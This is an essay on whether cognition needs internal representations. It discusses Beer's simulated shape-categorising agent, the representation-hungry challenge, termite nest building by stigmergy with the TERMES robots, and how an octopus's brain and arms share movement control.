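A governor only keeps one quantity steady, so defenders of dynamical explanation needed an example closer to cognition. Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that tells circles from diamonds. The agent moves left and right along the ground while shapes fall towards it one at a time. Its eye has seven rays that fan out upwards, and each ray gives a stronger signal the closer a shape is along it. The agent has to be underneath circles and well away from diamonds when they land.

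A network of 14 artificial neurons controls the agent. Seven receive signals from the rays, two drive the motors, and the other five, called interneurons, lie between them and also affect one another. Leaving out a scaling factor, each neuron's state *s*<sub>i</sub> follows the equation

*τ*<sub>i</sub> d*s*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*s*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ji</sub> *σ*(*s*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>) + *I*<sub>i</sub>.

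Here *I*<sub>i</sub> is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one, and *w*<sub>ji</sub> is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*. The function *σ* turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1, and *b*<sub>j</sub> sets how easily that neuron becomes active. The larger *τ*<sub>i</sub> is, the more slowly the neuron responds.

Beer used a computer program to find these numbers. It generated many networks, scored each on how close it came to circles and how far it stayed from diamonds, and made new variants of the best ones. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.8 per cent on the 24 starting positions the program had used, and 97 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

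The agent first moves under the shape and then swings from side to side. If the shape is a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent stops, but if it is a diamond, the agent soon moves away. The agent senses with only seven rays, so the two shapes look almost the same from far away, and moving about probably amplifies the small differences between them.

Beer then tested the agent much as a psychologist would test an animal. By changing the shapes, he found that the agent responded mainly to width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent usually caught shapes narrower than about 33 and avoided wider ones, though it also caught some that were about 40 wide. He also swapped circles for diamonds partway through their fall to find out when the agent decided, but he found no clear moment of decision. A swap could change the outcome at one point, make no difference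 a little later, and then matter again, until the action was almost over.

To explain this, Beer calculated how the agent would eventually move if a shape stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. The agent would move underneath the shape in some regions, move away in others, and stop in a region in the middle. But the shape keeps falling and the neurons take time to respond, so the agent repeatedly overshoots and turns back, swinging from side to side. With a circle, the swings die out in the middle region and the agent stays put. A wider shape crosses more of the rays while it is still high up, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so it leaves before it can settle.

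This analysis implied that the agent would catch diamonds by mistake in two further ranges of width, beyond the normal diamond's. Beer tried wider diamonds and found both ranges. The analysis also implied that briefly cutting one connection between two interneurons, just as the agent was about to settle, would make it avoid a circle it should have caught. This happened too. Correctly predicting errors that nobody had seen before is strong evidence that the explanation is right.

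Beer found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons has the role of representing width. Width affects the agent's movements only through the network, so the network's activity must carry some information about it. But the same interneurons are active at several points in both circle and diamond trials, and the effect of their activity depends on the agent's position and motion. Beer compares the agent's mistakes to those of a juggler whose timing slips. On his view, the agent doesn't represent shape at all, so it can't be misrepresenting a circle as a diamond. Nor does it represent its goal. The scoring rule that defined success was in the computer program that bred the agents.

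In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark admires the analysis but thinks the agent lacks something important. A child playing the same task as a video game may move the wrong way and know at once that it is a mistake, but be unable to stop in time. People can also read a "Do Not Flush" sign, understand it, and flush anyway. Beer's agent can't act against its own judgment in this way, because a single network does all its judging and acting, and its movements are the only sign of what it has judged. Clark suggests that one way to explain the human cases is to say that the person represents the goal of not flushing but flushes out of habit. His examples don't count against Beer's explanation of the agent, but they make it doubtful that the same kind of explanation would work for the child.

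Herbert, the governor and Beer's agent support the weaker of two anti-representationalist claims that Raleigh distinguishes in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*. The weaker claim is that explanations in psychology need not mention representations inside the mind's mechanisms, and the stronger is that it is confused to ascribe content to those mechanisms at all. The machines can't establish the stronger claim, because a working machine without representations doesn't show that it is confused to look for them in a brain.

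### Tasks about what isn't there

In *Doing without representing* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the best-known objection to generalising from machines like these. They welcomed the new research but thought that scepticism about representation went further than the evidence supported. Each machine deals with something that sends it a usable signal: the lamp shines on the vehicle, the can breaks Herbert's beam, the flywheel turns the governor's spindle, and the falling shape crosses the agent's rays. Some tasks offer no such signal, and Clark and Toribio call these "representation-hungry".

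Facchin describes the two kinds of representation-hungry problem in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. In one, the thing that matters is *absent*, so it sends no signal. Someone buying coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast gets signals from the supermarket but none from tomorrow's coffee. In the other, the thing is *abstract*, meaning here that its signals share no simple physical feature. The pope's belongings include a ring, robes and a staff, and nothing about the light they reflect marks them as the pope's.

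Clark and Toribio's main example is macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Other monkeys avoid fighting one they have seen grooming her, and they keep avoiding it long after the grooming is over. The grooming can no longer be guiding them, so they seem to remember it and to have some grasp of who ranks above whom.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh had already made a similar objection to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He agrees that perception can guide more behaviour than most people in AI had assumed. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, you can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never has to come out again to make room for another, so you don't need to think ahead. But Kirsh argues that perception is enough only for tasks like this, where the agent can perceive the cues it needs from where it is and no move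 that seems right now causes trouble later.

He lists five kinds of activity that often fail these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- preparing for things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- using information that isn't given from one's own point of view, such as a recipe or a piece of advice;
- solving problems, such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
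- creative activity, such as much of conversation.

When you make tea for guests, simple control systems might be enough for pouring and stirring, but you also have to work out how many cups to bring, how to fit them on the tray, and whether the pile will stay upright on the way to the sitting room. Similarly, if you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you will expect to see them on crutches, which helps you recognise them from a distance. Kirsh thinks it is impossible to explain this without concepts.

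But Kirsh is defending concepts, which are more demanding than representations. On his account, having a concept of red means understanding that apples, paint and other things can all be red. He thinks praying mantises certainly have no concepts and dogs may have only some elements of them. He also points out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with things in the world, so if that is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representations too. Kirsh's examples are therefore good evidence that people need more than Herbert had, but they provide little evidence about the macaques.

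### Memory without representation?

Beer grants that there is "some truth" in the complaint that his task isn't representation-hungry, since the shape is always in view. But he argues that an agent can act on more than its present surroundings without representations, as long as it has an internal state that changes slowly enough to outlast the stimulus. Such an agent can respond differently to the same thing because of earlier events, carry out a series of actions without a prompt for each, and prepare for what is coming. Every physical system has internal states, and few people would call them all representations.

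He is right that an internal state isn't automatically a representation. The methyl groups in *E. coli* outlast the conditions that produced them, yet it is debatable whether they represent anything. But this doesn't settle the case of the macaques. Suppose that seeing the grooming leaves a lasting change in a monkey's brain. If the change only makes the monkey back away from one particular rival, we could explain it as a learned reaction. If it also affects which allies the monkey looks for, and both effects stop when the female loses her rank, it would be much harder to explain without saying that the monkey remembers something about the two animals.

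### Is the information outside the agent?

Facchin instead argues that Clark and Toribio's challenge depends on an unstated and false assumption that when something is absent or abstract, the information an agent needs about it is generally missing from the surroundings too. For example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. It is too far away to see, and she has no mental map of the city, but she gets there by following signs, looking at the metro map, checking her phone and asking people.

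He gives many more examples. Expert bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks people have asked for, so that they don't have to remember the order. Several species of wasp mark the places they have searched with a chemical. Some robots with no memory storage can learn to take the correct turns in a maze, because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they need. Jumping spiders choose a roundabout route to their prey after moving about to look at the possible paths.

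Some of Facchin's examples concern abstract things. A female cricket can pick out a male's song from all the other sounds around her because the shape of her body makes her deaf to almost everything else. A simple artificial network can tell undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, though no single feature of the echo separates them. The network has no layer of units between input and output, which is where philosophers usually look for representations, so Facchin concludes that the echo itself contains enough information. This is a fair conclusion about the echo, although networks with a middle layer did better in the original experiments.

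These examples show that people and animals often need to carry much less information in their heads than one might think. They are less convincing as evidence that goals can be outside the head too. The signs to the trains, the toilets and the car park at Malpensa are the same for every passenger. Benedetta ends up at the cathedral and another passenger at a football match, so the passengers themselves must differ in some way. The information about *how* to reach the cathedral can be outside Benedetta, but the signs don't determine that she is going there. She could write "cathedral" on her hand, but she would still have to treat the note as an instruction. If she takes a bus when the metro is closed and walks when the bus breaks down, whatever keeps her heading for the cathedral meets Ward's test for representing a goal.

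Facchin anticipates a version of this objection, the question of why Benedetta follows the signs for the metro and not those for the toilets. He replies that he only wants to show that the challenge rests on a false assumption, not to explain what goes on in her head. He also says that he isn't arguing that there are no representations. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether Benedetta represents her goal.

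The challenge also probably doesn't need such a general assumption. It is aimed at anti-representationalists who say that *no* cognitive process involves representations. To show that this claim is premature, Clark and Toribio need only some cases in which the surroundings don't supply the information and nobody has explained the behaviour without representations. Facchin mentions dreaming and unprompted memories of events, but sets them aside as exceptions. Exceptions matter a great deal to a claim about all cognition, even though they don't matter to a claim about what is generally true.

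Facchin's second argument is that anti-representationalists have already met the challenge by realists' own standards. Realists usually hold that vision deals with abstract things, because a round image on the retina could come from a small ball nearby or a large one further off. They also say that signals from the limbs reach the brain too late to guide fast movements, so in a sense the moving body is absent. Yet Clark and Toribio accept that simple robots coordinate sensing and movement without representations. If sensing and movement are representation-hungry, Facchin argues, then these robots already perform representation-hungry tasks without representations.

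This argument conflates two claims. Clark and Toribio accept that particular robots manage without representations, and these robots have signals that suit them unusually well. A broken beam between Herbert's fingers isn't ambiguous the way an image on the retina is. A realist can consistently say that Herbert needs no representations to close its hand but that a person needs them to judge the size of a distant ball.

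### Why the challenge is not a proof

Clark and Toribio say only that representation-hungry tasks seem at first sight to need representations. They allow that these tasks might have some "unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation", but complain that nobody had produced one when they wrote. Facchin shows that some philosophers have misread them as arguing that such tasks are impossible without representations. Proving that would mean ruling out every possible mechanism without representations, which Clark and Toribio don't attempt. This would probably be hard, because the maze robots solve a task that Facchin counts as representation-hungry and have no memory storage.

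Ramsey, as Facchin reports, thought the challenge could become true by definition. If a representation-hungry task is one that involves thinking or reasoning, and thinking means using representations, then the task must require them. Defining the tasks by what is missing from the surroundings avoids this, because we can then establish that an animal performs the task before deciding what is inside the animal.

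An experiment could test Facchin's doubts about the macaques. He points out that scientists who study animal minds normally try to rule out simpler explanations before they credit an animal with representations. Dominant monkeys often show their rank in ways that even untrained people can see, and close allies tend to stay near each other. Other monkeys may therefore avoid the groomer just because they have learned to associate it with a powerful female who is usually nearby. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let only one of two monkeys see the grooming, then have both meet the groomer with the female out of sight. If only the monkey that saw the grooming backed away, the difference would have to come from something it retained from that scene. The experimenter could then test whether that inner state affects one fixed response or many.

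## Do termites need a plan of the mound they build?

Some of Facchin's wasps mark the places they have searched, so they don't need to remember them. Termites seem to rely on their surroundings much more heavily. Millions of blind workers can build a mound several metres tall, though each comes across only a tiny part of the work. When people put up a building together, somebody usually has a drawing of it. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites instead coordinate through *stigmergy*, in which traces of earlier work prompt further work.

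### Building one pellet at a time

In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe Grassé's account of how termites build a pillar. At first, workers drop pellets of soil at random. Each pellet contains a chemical signal, the "cement pheromone", which spreads into the air around it. A worker that smells the signal is more likely to drop its own pellet there. Two pellets smell more strongly than one, so the next worker is even more likely to add a third. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it grows quickly into a pillar or a strip of wall.

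The signal also fades, and neighbouring heaps compete for pellets, so the pillars end up some distance apart. If there are too few workers, the signal disappears between visits and no pillar forms. In 1977 Jean-Louis Deneubourg produced a mathematical model in which regularly spaced pillars appear in this way, without any rule about how far apart they should be.

Paper wasps show how a simple preference can determine the shape of a nest. They add six-sided cells to a flat comb, and each new cell shares walls with its neighbours. In real colonies, the probability of building was 0.55 at a site with three walls already in place and 0.057 at a site with two. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe simulations of wasps that respond only to these two kinds of site. When the simulated wasps built at every such site they came to, the comb had ragged edges and several lobes. When they built with the probabilities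 measured in real colonies, the comb came out round, like a natural one, because they filled in corners before starting new rows.

Damaging an insect's nest can reveal whether the insect is comparing its work with a plan. The solitary wasp *Paralastor* builds a curved mud funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and each finished stage is the cue for the next. In a 1978 experiment, Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. The hole resembled the nest entrance, which is the cue for starting a funnel. A wasp comparing the funnel with a plan would presumably have patched the hole.

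### The search for the cue

Biologists now doubt that termites use a cement pheromone. Workers recognise freshly deposited soil, but they may just be attracted to the general smell of the colony. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* (2017) reports that in two species of *Macrotermes*, a group of mound builders, early building depended mainly on digging. Workers were more likely to dig where more termites were already digging, and the digging sites then guided where they put the soil. In *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*, Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2019) found instead that termites moved more soil where the surface was more sharply curved, but not where it was higher or steeper.

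Termites often dig and drop soil in almost the same places, so it was hard to tell which activity a cue was prompting. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, separated the two by giving termites loose pellets, so that they could build without digging. (Facchini is a different person from the philosopher Facchin.)

The researchers put 50 workers and 5 soldiers of *Coptotermes gestroi* in a dish with a thin disc of damp clay, 5 centimetres across. In 16 trials there were two clay pillars in the middle, in 11 there was a short clay wall, and in 6 there was neither. The pillars and wall were 6 millimetres high. The researchers had heated the loose pellets to 100 degrees for an hour to remove any chemical marks. A camera photographed the dish every 20 seconds for at least a day.

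The termites picked up pellets from all over the disc, but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the edge of the disc. Even when corrected for how much time the termites spent in each place, the peaks in dropping were ten times higher than the peaks in picking up.

The tip of a pillar is both its highest and most curved part. The top of the wall is the same height all along, but it is most curved at its ends. In 7 of the 11 wall trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, so curvature seems to matter more than height. But curvature didn't explain why the termites also left many pellets on the edge of the disc, which was almost flat.

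Facchini and colleagues argue that these places have rapid evaporation in common. Close to a wet surface, water vapour spreads by diffusion. Around a wet ball of radius *R*, the humidity at distance *r* from the centre is

*h*(*r*) = *h*<sub>far</sub> + (*h*<sub>surface</sub> − *h*<sub>far</sub>) *R*/*r*.

How fast water evaporates from each patch of surface depends on how steeply the humidity falls there. For a ball of radius *R*, that gradient is (*h*<sub>surface</sub> − *h*<sub>far</sub>)/*R*, so halving the radius doubles the rate of evaporation from each patch. A sharp tip behaves like a small ball. At the edge of the disc, wet clay meets dry plastic, so the humidity falls steeply even though the surface hardly curves.

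To see where water was evaporating, the researchers set up the same dishes without termites and wetted the clay with a strong solution of sodium bicarbonate, a salt that stays behind when the water evaporates. The salt built up at the tips of the pillars, along the top of the wall and around the edge of the disc, closely matching the places where termites had dropped their pellets.

The experiment is good evidence that termites don't need a cement pheromone to start building, since they built on fresh clay with sterilised pellets. It is weaker evidence that they respond to evaporation itself, because the researchers didn't vary the evaporation while keeping the shape the same. The clay also stayed wet throughout. In drier conditions, moisture from newly dropped pellets might keep the termites building, and Facchini and colleagues admit that this effect would be very hard to tell apart from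 that of a pheromone.

### A nest from one equation

Explaining where the first pellets go is much easier than explaining a whole nest. Facchini, Lazarescu and colleagues (2020), in *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features*, tried to do this for *Nasutitermes*, termites that build sponge-like nests in trees. Their model contains no termites. It gives every point in space a number *f* between 0 and 1, and counts the point as part of a wall if *f* is above 0.5. The nest then grows according to

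∂*f*/∂*t* = −*d* *f*(1 − *f*) Δ*f* − Δ²*f*.

Here Δ*f* compares *f* at a point with the average around it, and is negative where *f* is higher than that average. This happens on the surface of a wall's outer edge, where most of the surroundings are empty, so the first term makes the edge grow. The factor *f*(1 − *f*) confines this growth to surfaces because it is zero in empty space and in solid wall. The second term smooths out very fine detail.

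The only adjustable number is *d*, which sets the distance between walls. A small ripple in *f* with wavenumber *k*, meaning 2π divided by its wavelength, grows at the rate *dk*²/4 − *k*⁴. This rate is greatest when *k* = √(*d*/8), so ripples with a wavelength of about 2π√(8/*d*) grow fastest.

Starting from a small piece of nest, the simulated walls spread, branched and merged until they filled the available space. The researchers compared the simulated nests with scans of real nests from two species. Both had a typical distance between walls and many saddle-shaped surfaces. A saddle curves upwards in one direction and downwards in the other, so its average curvature is zero and the model adds no material there.

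The model shows that an intricate nest doesn't require a description of the finished nest, but it doesn't establish that termites follow its equation, since very similar mathematics describes how a thin plate buckles under pressure. *Nasutitermes* nests are also unusually uniform, and the model doesn't explain how *Macrotermes* build a mound with a royal chamber, fungus gardens and air shafts.

### Robots that carry a blueprint

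Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, used stigmergy to build structures that a user specifies in advance. Their TERMES robots are small climbing machines that carry foam bricks. Before work starts, a program called a compiler turns the user's design into a "structpath", a ground plan that gives the number of bricks wanted at each site and the directions in which robots may travel between neighbouring sites. Every robot gets the same structpath.

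A robot climbs onto the structure at a fixed starting brick, follows the permitted directions and keeps track of its position by counting the sites it passes. It can examine only the sites next to it. Let *H* be the number of bricks wanted at a site and *h* the number already there. A robot carrying a brick may add it if:

- *h* is less than *H*;
- each neighbouring site that leads to this one is either higher already or finished;
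- each neighbouring site that this one leads to has the same height, unless the design puts a step of more than one brick between them.

Suppose the user wants a row of three stacks that are one, two and one bricks high, and the first stack is in place. A robot adds a brick to the middle site. The next robot finds that the middle site needs another brick, but the third site is still empty. Adding the brick now would create a drop of two bricks, and the robots can manage only one. So the robot moves on and fills the third site, and a later robot finishes the middle.

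Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete any structure for which the compiler can find a structpath. They demonstrated the system with three robots. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, the robots can recover from unexpected changes to the structure, and if one breaks, the others carry on.

Werfel and colleagues say that a structpath differs from a traditional plan because it doesn't prescribe a series of actions and the robots can place the bricks in many different orders. But it specifies the finished structure, site by site. Changing one of its numbers changes what the robots build, and the same structpath can produce the same structure through many different movements. It therefore seems to pass Ward's test for representing a goal, as an ordinary blueprint does.

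The TERMES robots coordinate by stigmergy, responding to local cues, yet each carries a complete plan of the structure. So the fact that termites respond to local cues doesn't show that they have no plan.

The same robots can also build without a fixed design. In one program, a robot that reaches the end of a path sometimes turns left or right, and it adds a brick only if the space ahead is clear. Each run produces a different network of branching paths, always with room for robots to get past. *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) likewise describes agents that form canals without a map of the intended canals.

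### Is there a plan in the workers?

Termites could in principle be like the TERMES robots, with each worker inheriting a plan of the mound. The variety of their nests makes this less likely. *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor* (Mizumoto and Bourguignon, 2020) proposes that most termites share the same building rules, and that nests differ because conditions vary and some species respond to them more strongly than others. As evidence, it notes that some species can build covered walkways even though they don't in the wild. An inherited plan could include different designs for different conditions, but the models of nest building haven't had to include a plan.

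Individual termites have some memory and use *proprioception*, the sense of how their own body is positioned and moving. In earlier experiments, termites remembered the distance home and learned to avoid one arm of a Y-shaped maze. Ohzawa and Gunji (2026), in *Revisiting absent trails*, tested whether 88 workers would remember where they had met a scent. The scent came from a dot of ballpoint ink, which contains components of the pheromone that termites use to mark trails. The researchers later removed the paper with the dot on it. A control group had blank paper.

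In the next ten minutes, termites that had met the ink entered a small circle around its former position 3.65 times on average, compared with 3.38 times in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance. They also made more trips towards the general area over half an hour, but that difference was only just statistically significant. At most, the termites roughly remembered where the scent had been, which is very different from representing a mound that doesn't exist yet.

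A more direct test would be to level a half-built structure, smooth and wet the clay evenly, and see whether the termites rebuild the same layout. If they did, something other than the shape and moisture of the clay must have preserved the layout. Repeating the test with new workers from the same colony would show whether the layout was in the original workers' memories.

### Is there a plan in the colony?

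When a colony closes a gap in its mound, its behaviour is goal-directed even if no worker represents the goal.

A simple response to humidity might explain part of this. Bardunias, Calovi and colleagues (2020), in *The extension of internal humidity levels beyond the soil surface*, found that humid air from a *Macrotermes* mound extends a short way outside it, in a "bubble" that wind can disrupt. They suggest that the bubble guides building. Carey, Bardunias and colleagues (2021), in *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*, tested the idea with a robot in a model tunnel. The robot carried blocks towards the opening, dripping water to imitate wet soil. When the humidity fell below 75 per cent, it put its block down against the nearest wall or a block it had already placed.

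In still air, the water and the new blocks moved the humid zone outwards, and the robot extended the tunnel. When a fan blew across the opening, the humid zone ended sooner and the robot closed the tunnel. It also closed the tunnel when it had no water to drip. Real mounds grow mostly in the rainy season, and mainly at night, when the air is usually still. The researchers moved a transparent roof forward by hand, and the robot navigated by camera. But whether it extended or sealed the tunnel depended only on humidity, and it had no state that represented a gap.

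If the colony has a goal, the climate inside the mound is a better candidate than any particular shape. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* (Oberst, Lai and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inner nest of *Macrotermes bellicosus* stays at about 30 degrees with very humid air. The same species builds mounds with thick, smooth walls in forests and thin, ridged walls in open savannah. But a system can keep a quantity steady without representing its target value, as the Watt governor does.

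Some researchers think the structure stores information. Theraulaz and Bonabeau write that the colony "records its activity in part in the physical environment". Oberst and colleagues say the shape of the surface can provide a longer-lasting memory than pheromones. Facchini and colleagues call differences in moisture a "local blueprint for construction".

A pillar carries information about where termites have worked, but it probably doesn't represent this. If a pillar means "termites have built here", the pillars in the 2024 experiment were false, because the researchers had made them. But the termites that built on them seem to have been responding normally to evaporation, and it made no difference who had made the pillar. A teleosemanticist might say that the pillar means "build here". On Ward's account, however, it would only be a trigger, because all it does is make a worker drop its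 pellet.

For a colony to represent its goal, some state of the colony or the mound would have to specify a result that doesn't exist yet. Changing that state should make the colony work towards a different result, by digging in one place and building in another if necessary. Nobody has shown that a termite colony has a state like this.

The royal chamber might be the best place to look for a representation of the goal. Facchini and colleagues mention evidence that in *Macrotermes subhyalinus*, a pheromone from the queen helps to guide the chamber's construction. If workers build where her scent has a certain strength, the chamber will fit her without any termite representing its size. But if they also dug away walls that were too close to her, the same scent would produce a chamber of the right size through two different behaviours. There would then be a much stronger case that the scent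 represents the goal than that a pillar does.

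## How do an octopus's brain and arms divide the control of movement?

Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still reach, grip and recoil. If the arms can do that much by themselves, the brain may need to represent very little about how they move.

### Most of the neurons are in the arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. Carls-Diamante (2021), in *Explanation Within Arm’s Reach*, gives estimates for each part of the nervous system:

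| Part | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million |
| The two optic lobes, which process vision | 120–180 million |
| The eight arms together | about 350 million |

Each arm of an octopus has nearly as many neurons as the central brain. Each arm also has about 240 million sensory receptors, but only about 30,000 nerve fibres link the brain to the rest of the nervous system. Even if all these fibres carried signals from the arms, there would be more than 60,000 receptors for each fibre, so the arms must combine and summarise most of what they sense before any of it reaches the brain.

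A thick nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm, rather like a spinal cord. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024; journal version 2025) reports that the neurons in this cord form segments, about 7.5 for each sucker. Nerves leave the cord through the gaps between segments. Nerves from neighbouring gaps reach different parts of the arm's muscle, so several segments have to work together to move the arm.

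The nerves to the suckers are arranged in a more orderly way. Neighbouring nerves go to neighbouring parts of a sucker and keep the same order inside the cord. Olson and colleagues call this map of the sucker "suckerotopy". They also found that squid have clear segments in their sucker-lined arms but not in the bare stalks of their tentacles. The segments are therefore probably involved in controlling suckers.

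Local segments don't explain how distant parts of an arm coordinate. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, traced the long fibres in the arm's nerve cord. The main bundle between arm and brain has four parts, one connecting mainly with the suckers and three mainly with the arm muscles. Some of its fibres seem to link places within the same arm, and four more tracts run lengthwise elsewhere in the cord. An arm therefore has the wiring to coordinate its suckers without sending signals through the brain, although anatomy alone can't show how much the arm uses it.

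A ring of fibres also joins the arms at their bases, and UChicago Biological Sciences' *Octopus Study Reveals ‘an Entirely New Way of Designing a Nervous System’* describes smaller nerve cords that connect arms on opposite sides of the body.

### What an arm can do without the brain

When an octopus reaches for something, a bend forms in the arm and travels towards the tip, pushed by a wave of stiffening muscle. *Organization of octopus arm movements* (1996) reports that the bend speeds up and slows down in the same way in every reach, apart from differences in overall speed and distance. Two arms that extended together moved identically. The pattern was also the same when the octopus wasn't reaching for anything in particular.

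A soft arm can bend at any point and in any direction, so controlling every part of it separately would be extremely difficult. The travelling bend makes control much simpler. According to *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, the brain has to set only three or four quantities for a reach: two for the direction of the arm's base, one to drive the wave of stiffening, and possibly another for how much the arm lengthens.

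An octopus's arm can control its own extension once the movement is triggered. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm by touch or with electrical pulses. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact octopus.

According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, severed arms can also grip with their suckers, probe, and recoil from harmful stimuli. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes an experiment in which amputated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine. The brain normally regulates this response. When experimenters removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses could no longer reject objects unless one particular region of that part remained.

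In *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical signals from the nerve cords of detached arms. A computer model used features of these signals to predict with about 89 per cent confidence whether the arm would move, and with about 75 per cent confidence whether it would swing sideways or grasp. The signals therefore carry information about the coming movement, but they may only trigger it, so this doesn't show that anything in the arm represents a goal.

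The movements of severed arms are easy to overinterpret. The extension that Sumbre and colleagues produced looks like a reach, but it has no target. In an intact octopus, something has to aim the arm. Our Narratives points out that a mouse's spinal cord can also control walking movements after it has lost contact with the brain, and few people would conclude from this that the mouse's brain represents nothing.

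### Making an elbow

Bringing food to the mouth requires more precision than reaching. A person does it by bending the elbow, which is always in the same place. An octopus has to make an elbow by stiffening its arm into three segments, a little like an upper arm, a forearm and a hand, with suckers on the last one holding the food. The first two segments are about the same length, so the position of the elbow depends on where along the arm the food is.

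One might expect the brain to measure the distance to the food and divide it by two. Instead, contact with the food sets off waves of muscle activity that travel towards each other along the arm, and the elbow forms where they collide. Suppose that one wave starts at the base of the arm and moves outwards at speed *u*, while the other starts at the food, a distance *L* away, and moves inwards at speed *v*. If they start together, they meet after a time *L*/(*u* + *v*), at a distance

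*x* = *uL*/(*u* + *v*)

from the base. If the speeds are equal, *x* is *L*/2, wherever the food is. Neurons and muscles produce the waves, but none of them needs a signal that stands for the length of the arm.

Carls-Diamante calls this *morphological computation*, meaning that interactions between parts of the body produce a result that the nervous system would otherwise have to calculate. The Watt governor is a similar case, and some realists say that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. It is harder to say what the collision point could represent, because it is where the octopus's arm bends, whereas the governor's linkage uses the angle of the arms to adjust a valve somewhere else.

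Carls-Diamante argues that octopus fetching needs a hybrid explanation, in which one part involves representations, another doesn't, and neither can replace the other. In humans, a single kind of explanation can cover the whole movement, in which the brain represents the positions of the hand and target and uses them to work out how the joints should move. The most natural division for the octopus is that the brain represents the kind of action, such as fetching, while the colliding waves determine where the arm bends. Carls-Diamante (2019) argues more generally in *The octopus mind* that tasks which depend on representation in humans may depend on simpler processes in octopuses, some of which might not be cognitive.

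The colliding waves are good evidence for the non-representational half of this explanation. The representational half is less secure, because the brain could start a fetch with a simple trigger. *Octopus arms exhibit exceptional flexibility* reports that an octopus with its arm in a confined space pulled the food straight in without making an elbow, which hints that the brain does more than this. If the same brain state can lead to either movement, it passes Ward's test for representing a goal. But the straight pull could have its own command, and we can't tell which is true by watching the arm.

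### Looking for a map of the body

In humans and other vertebrates, part of the brain has a *somatotopic* map, in which neighbouring areas correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. Stimulating one place in a person's motor cortex may make the hand twitch, and stimulating a place nearby may move the arm instead.

Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues (2009), in *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, looked for a map of the body in the basal lobes, the highest centres for controlling movement in the octopus brain. They stimulated these lobes with small electrodes while the octopuses moved freely. Weak stimulation produced simple movements, and stronger stimulation combined them into complex ones. But no site moved one arm alone, and the sites that produced any given movement were scattered over wide regions.

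These results suggest that the brain specifies a kind of movement and sends the same command to several arms. Binyamin Hochner, one of the researchers, takes a similar view of crawling. He thinks that the brain issues "high-level, goal-oriented commands" and that neurons in the arms work out the details, according to Scientific American's *Octopuses Propelled by Wormlike Movement*.

But a command that goes to several arms doesn't explain how an octopus can extend just one. Zullo and colleagues proposed that a "gate" normally blocks the command, and that sight or touch opens the gate for a particular arm. Their proposal doesn't explain what connects the sight of an arm, or a touch on it, with the right gate.

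### One arm in a maze

For a long time, many researchers doubted that the octopus brain could keep track of a single arm. The zoologist Martin Wells argued that this would take an exceptional computing mechanism, and he saw no evidence of one in any soft-bodied animal. Octopuses had repeatedly failed tasks that required combining information about a reward with information about where their arms were.

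In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could guide one arm by sight in a maze with three possible choices. The experiment left open whether the brain also used information from the arm itself.

Gutnick's later mazes were opaque and shaped like a Y, so the octopus could see neither its arm nor the food. OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?* describes two experiments. In the first, six octopuses had to learn whether the food they could reach was on the left or the right. Both sides had food, but a net blocked it on the wrong side, so smell alone wouldn't have helped. Five learned to push or unroll an arm quickly in the correct direction.

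In the second experiment, one branch of the maze was rough and the other smooth. Another six octopuses had to learn which texture led to food, and the correct texture could be on either side. Five succeeded, moving more slowly than the octopuses in the first experiment. They felt one branch first, then either continued or switched to the other.

The texture experiment is better evidence that the brain uses what an arm feels. In the direction experiment, an octopus might have learned to repeat whatever command had last brought it food, without sensing where its arm went. That wouldn't work in the texture experiment, because the correct side kept changing.

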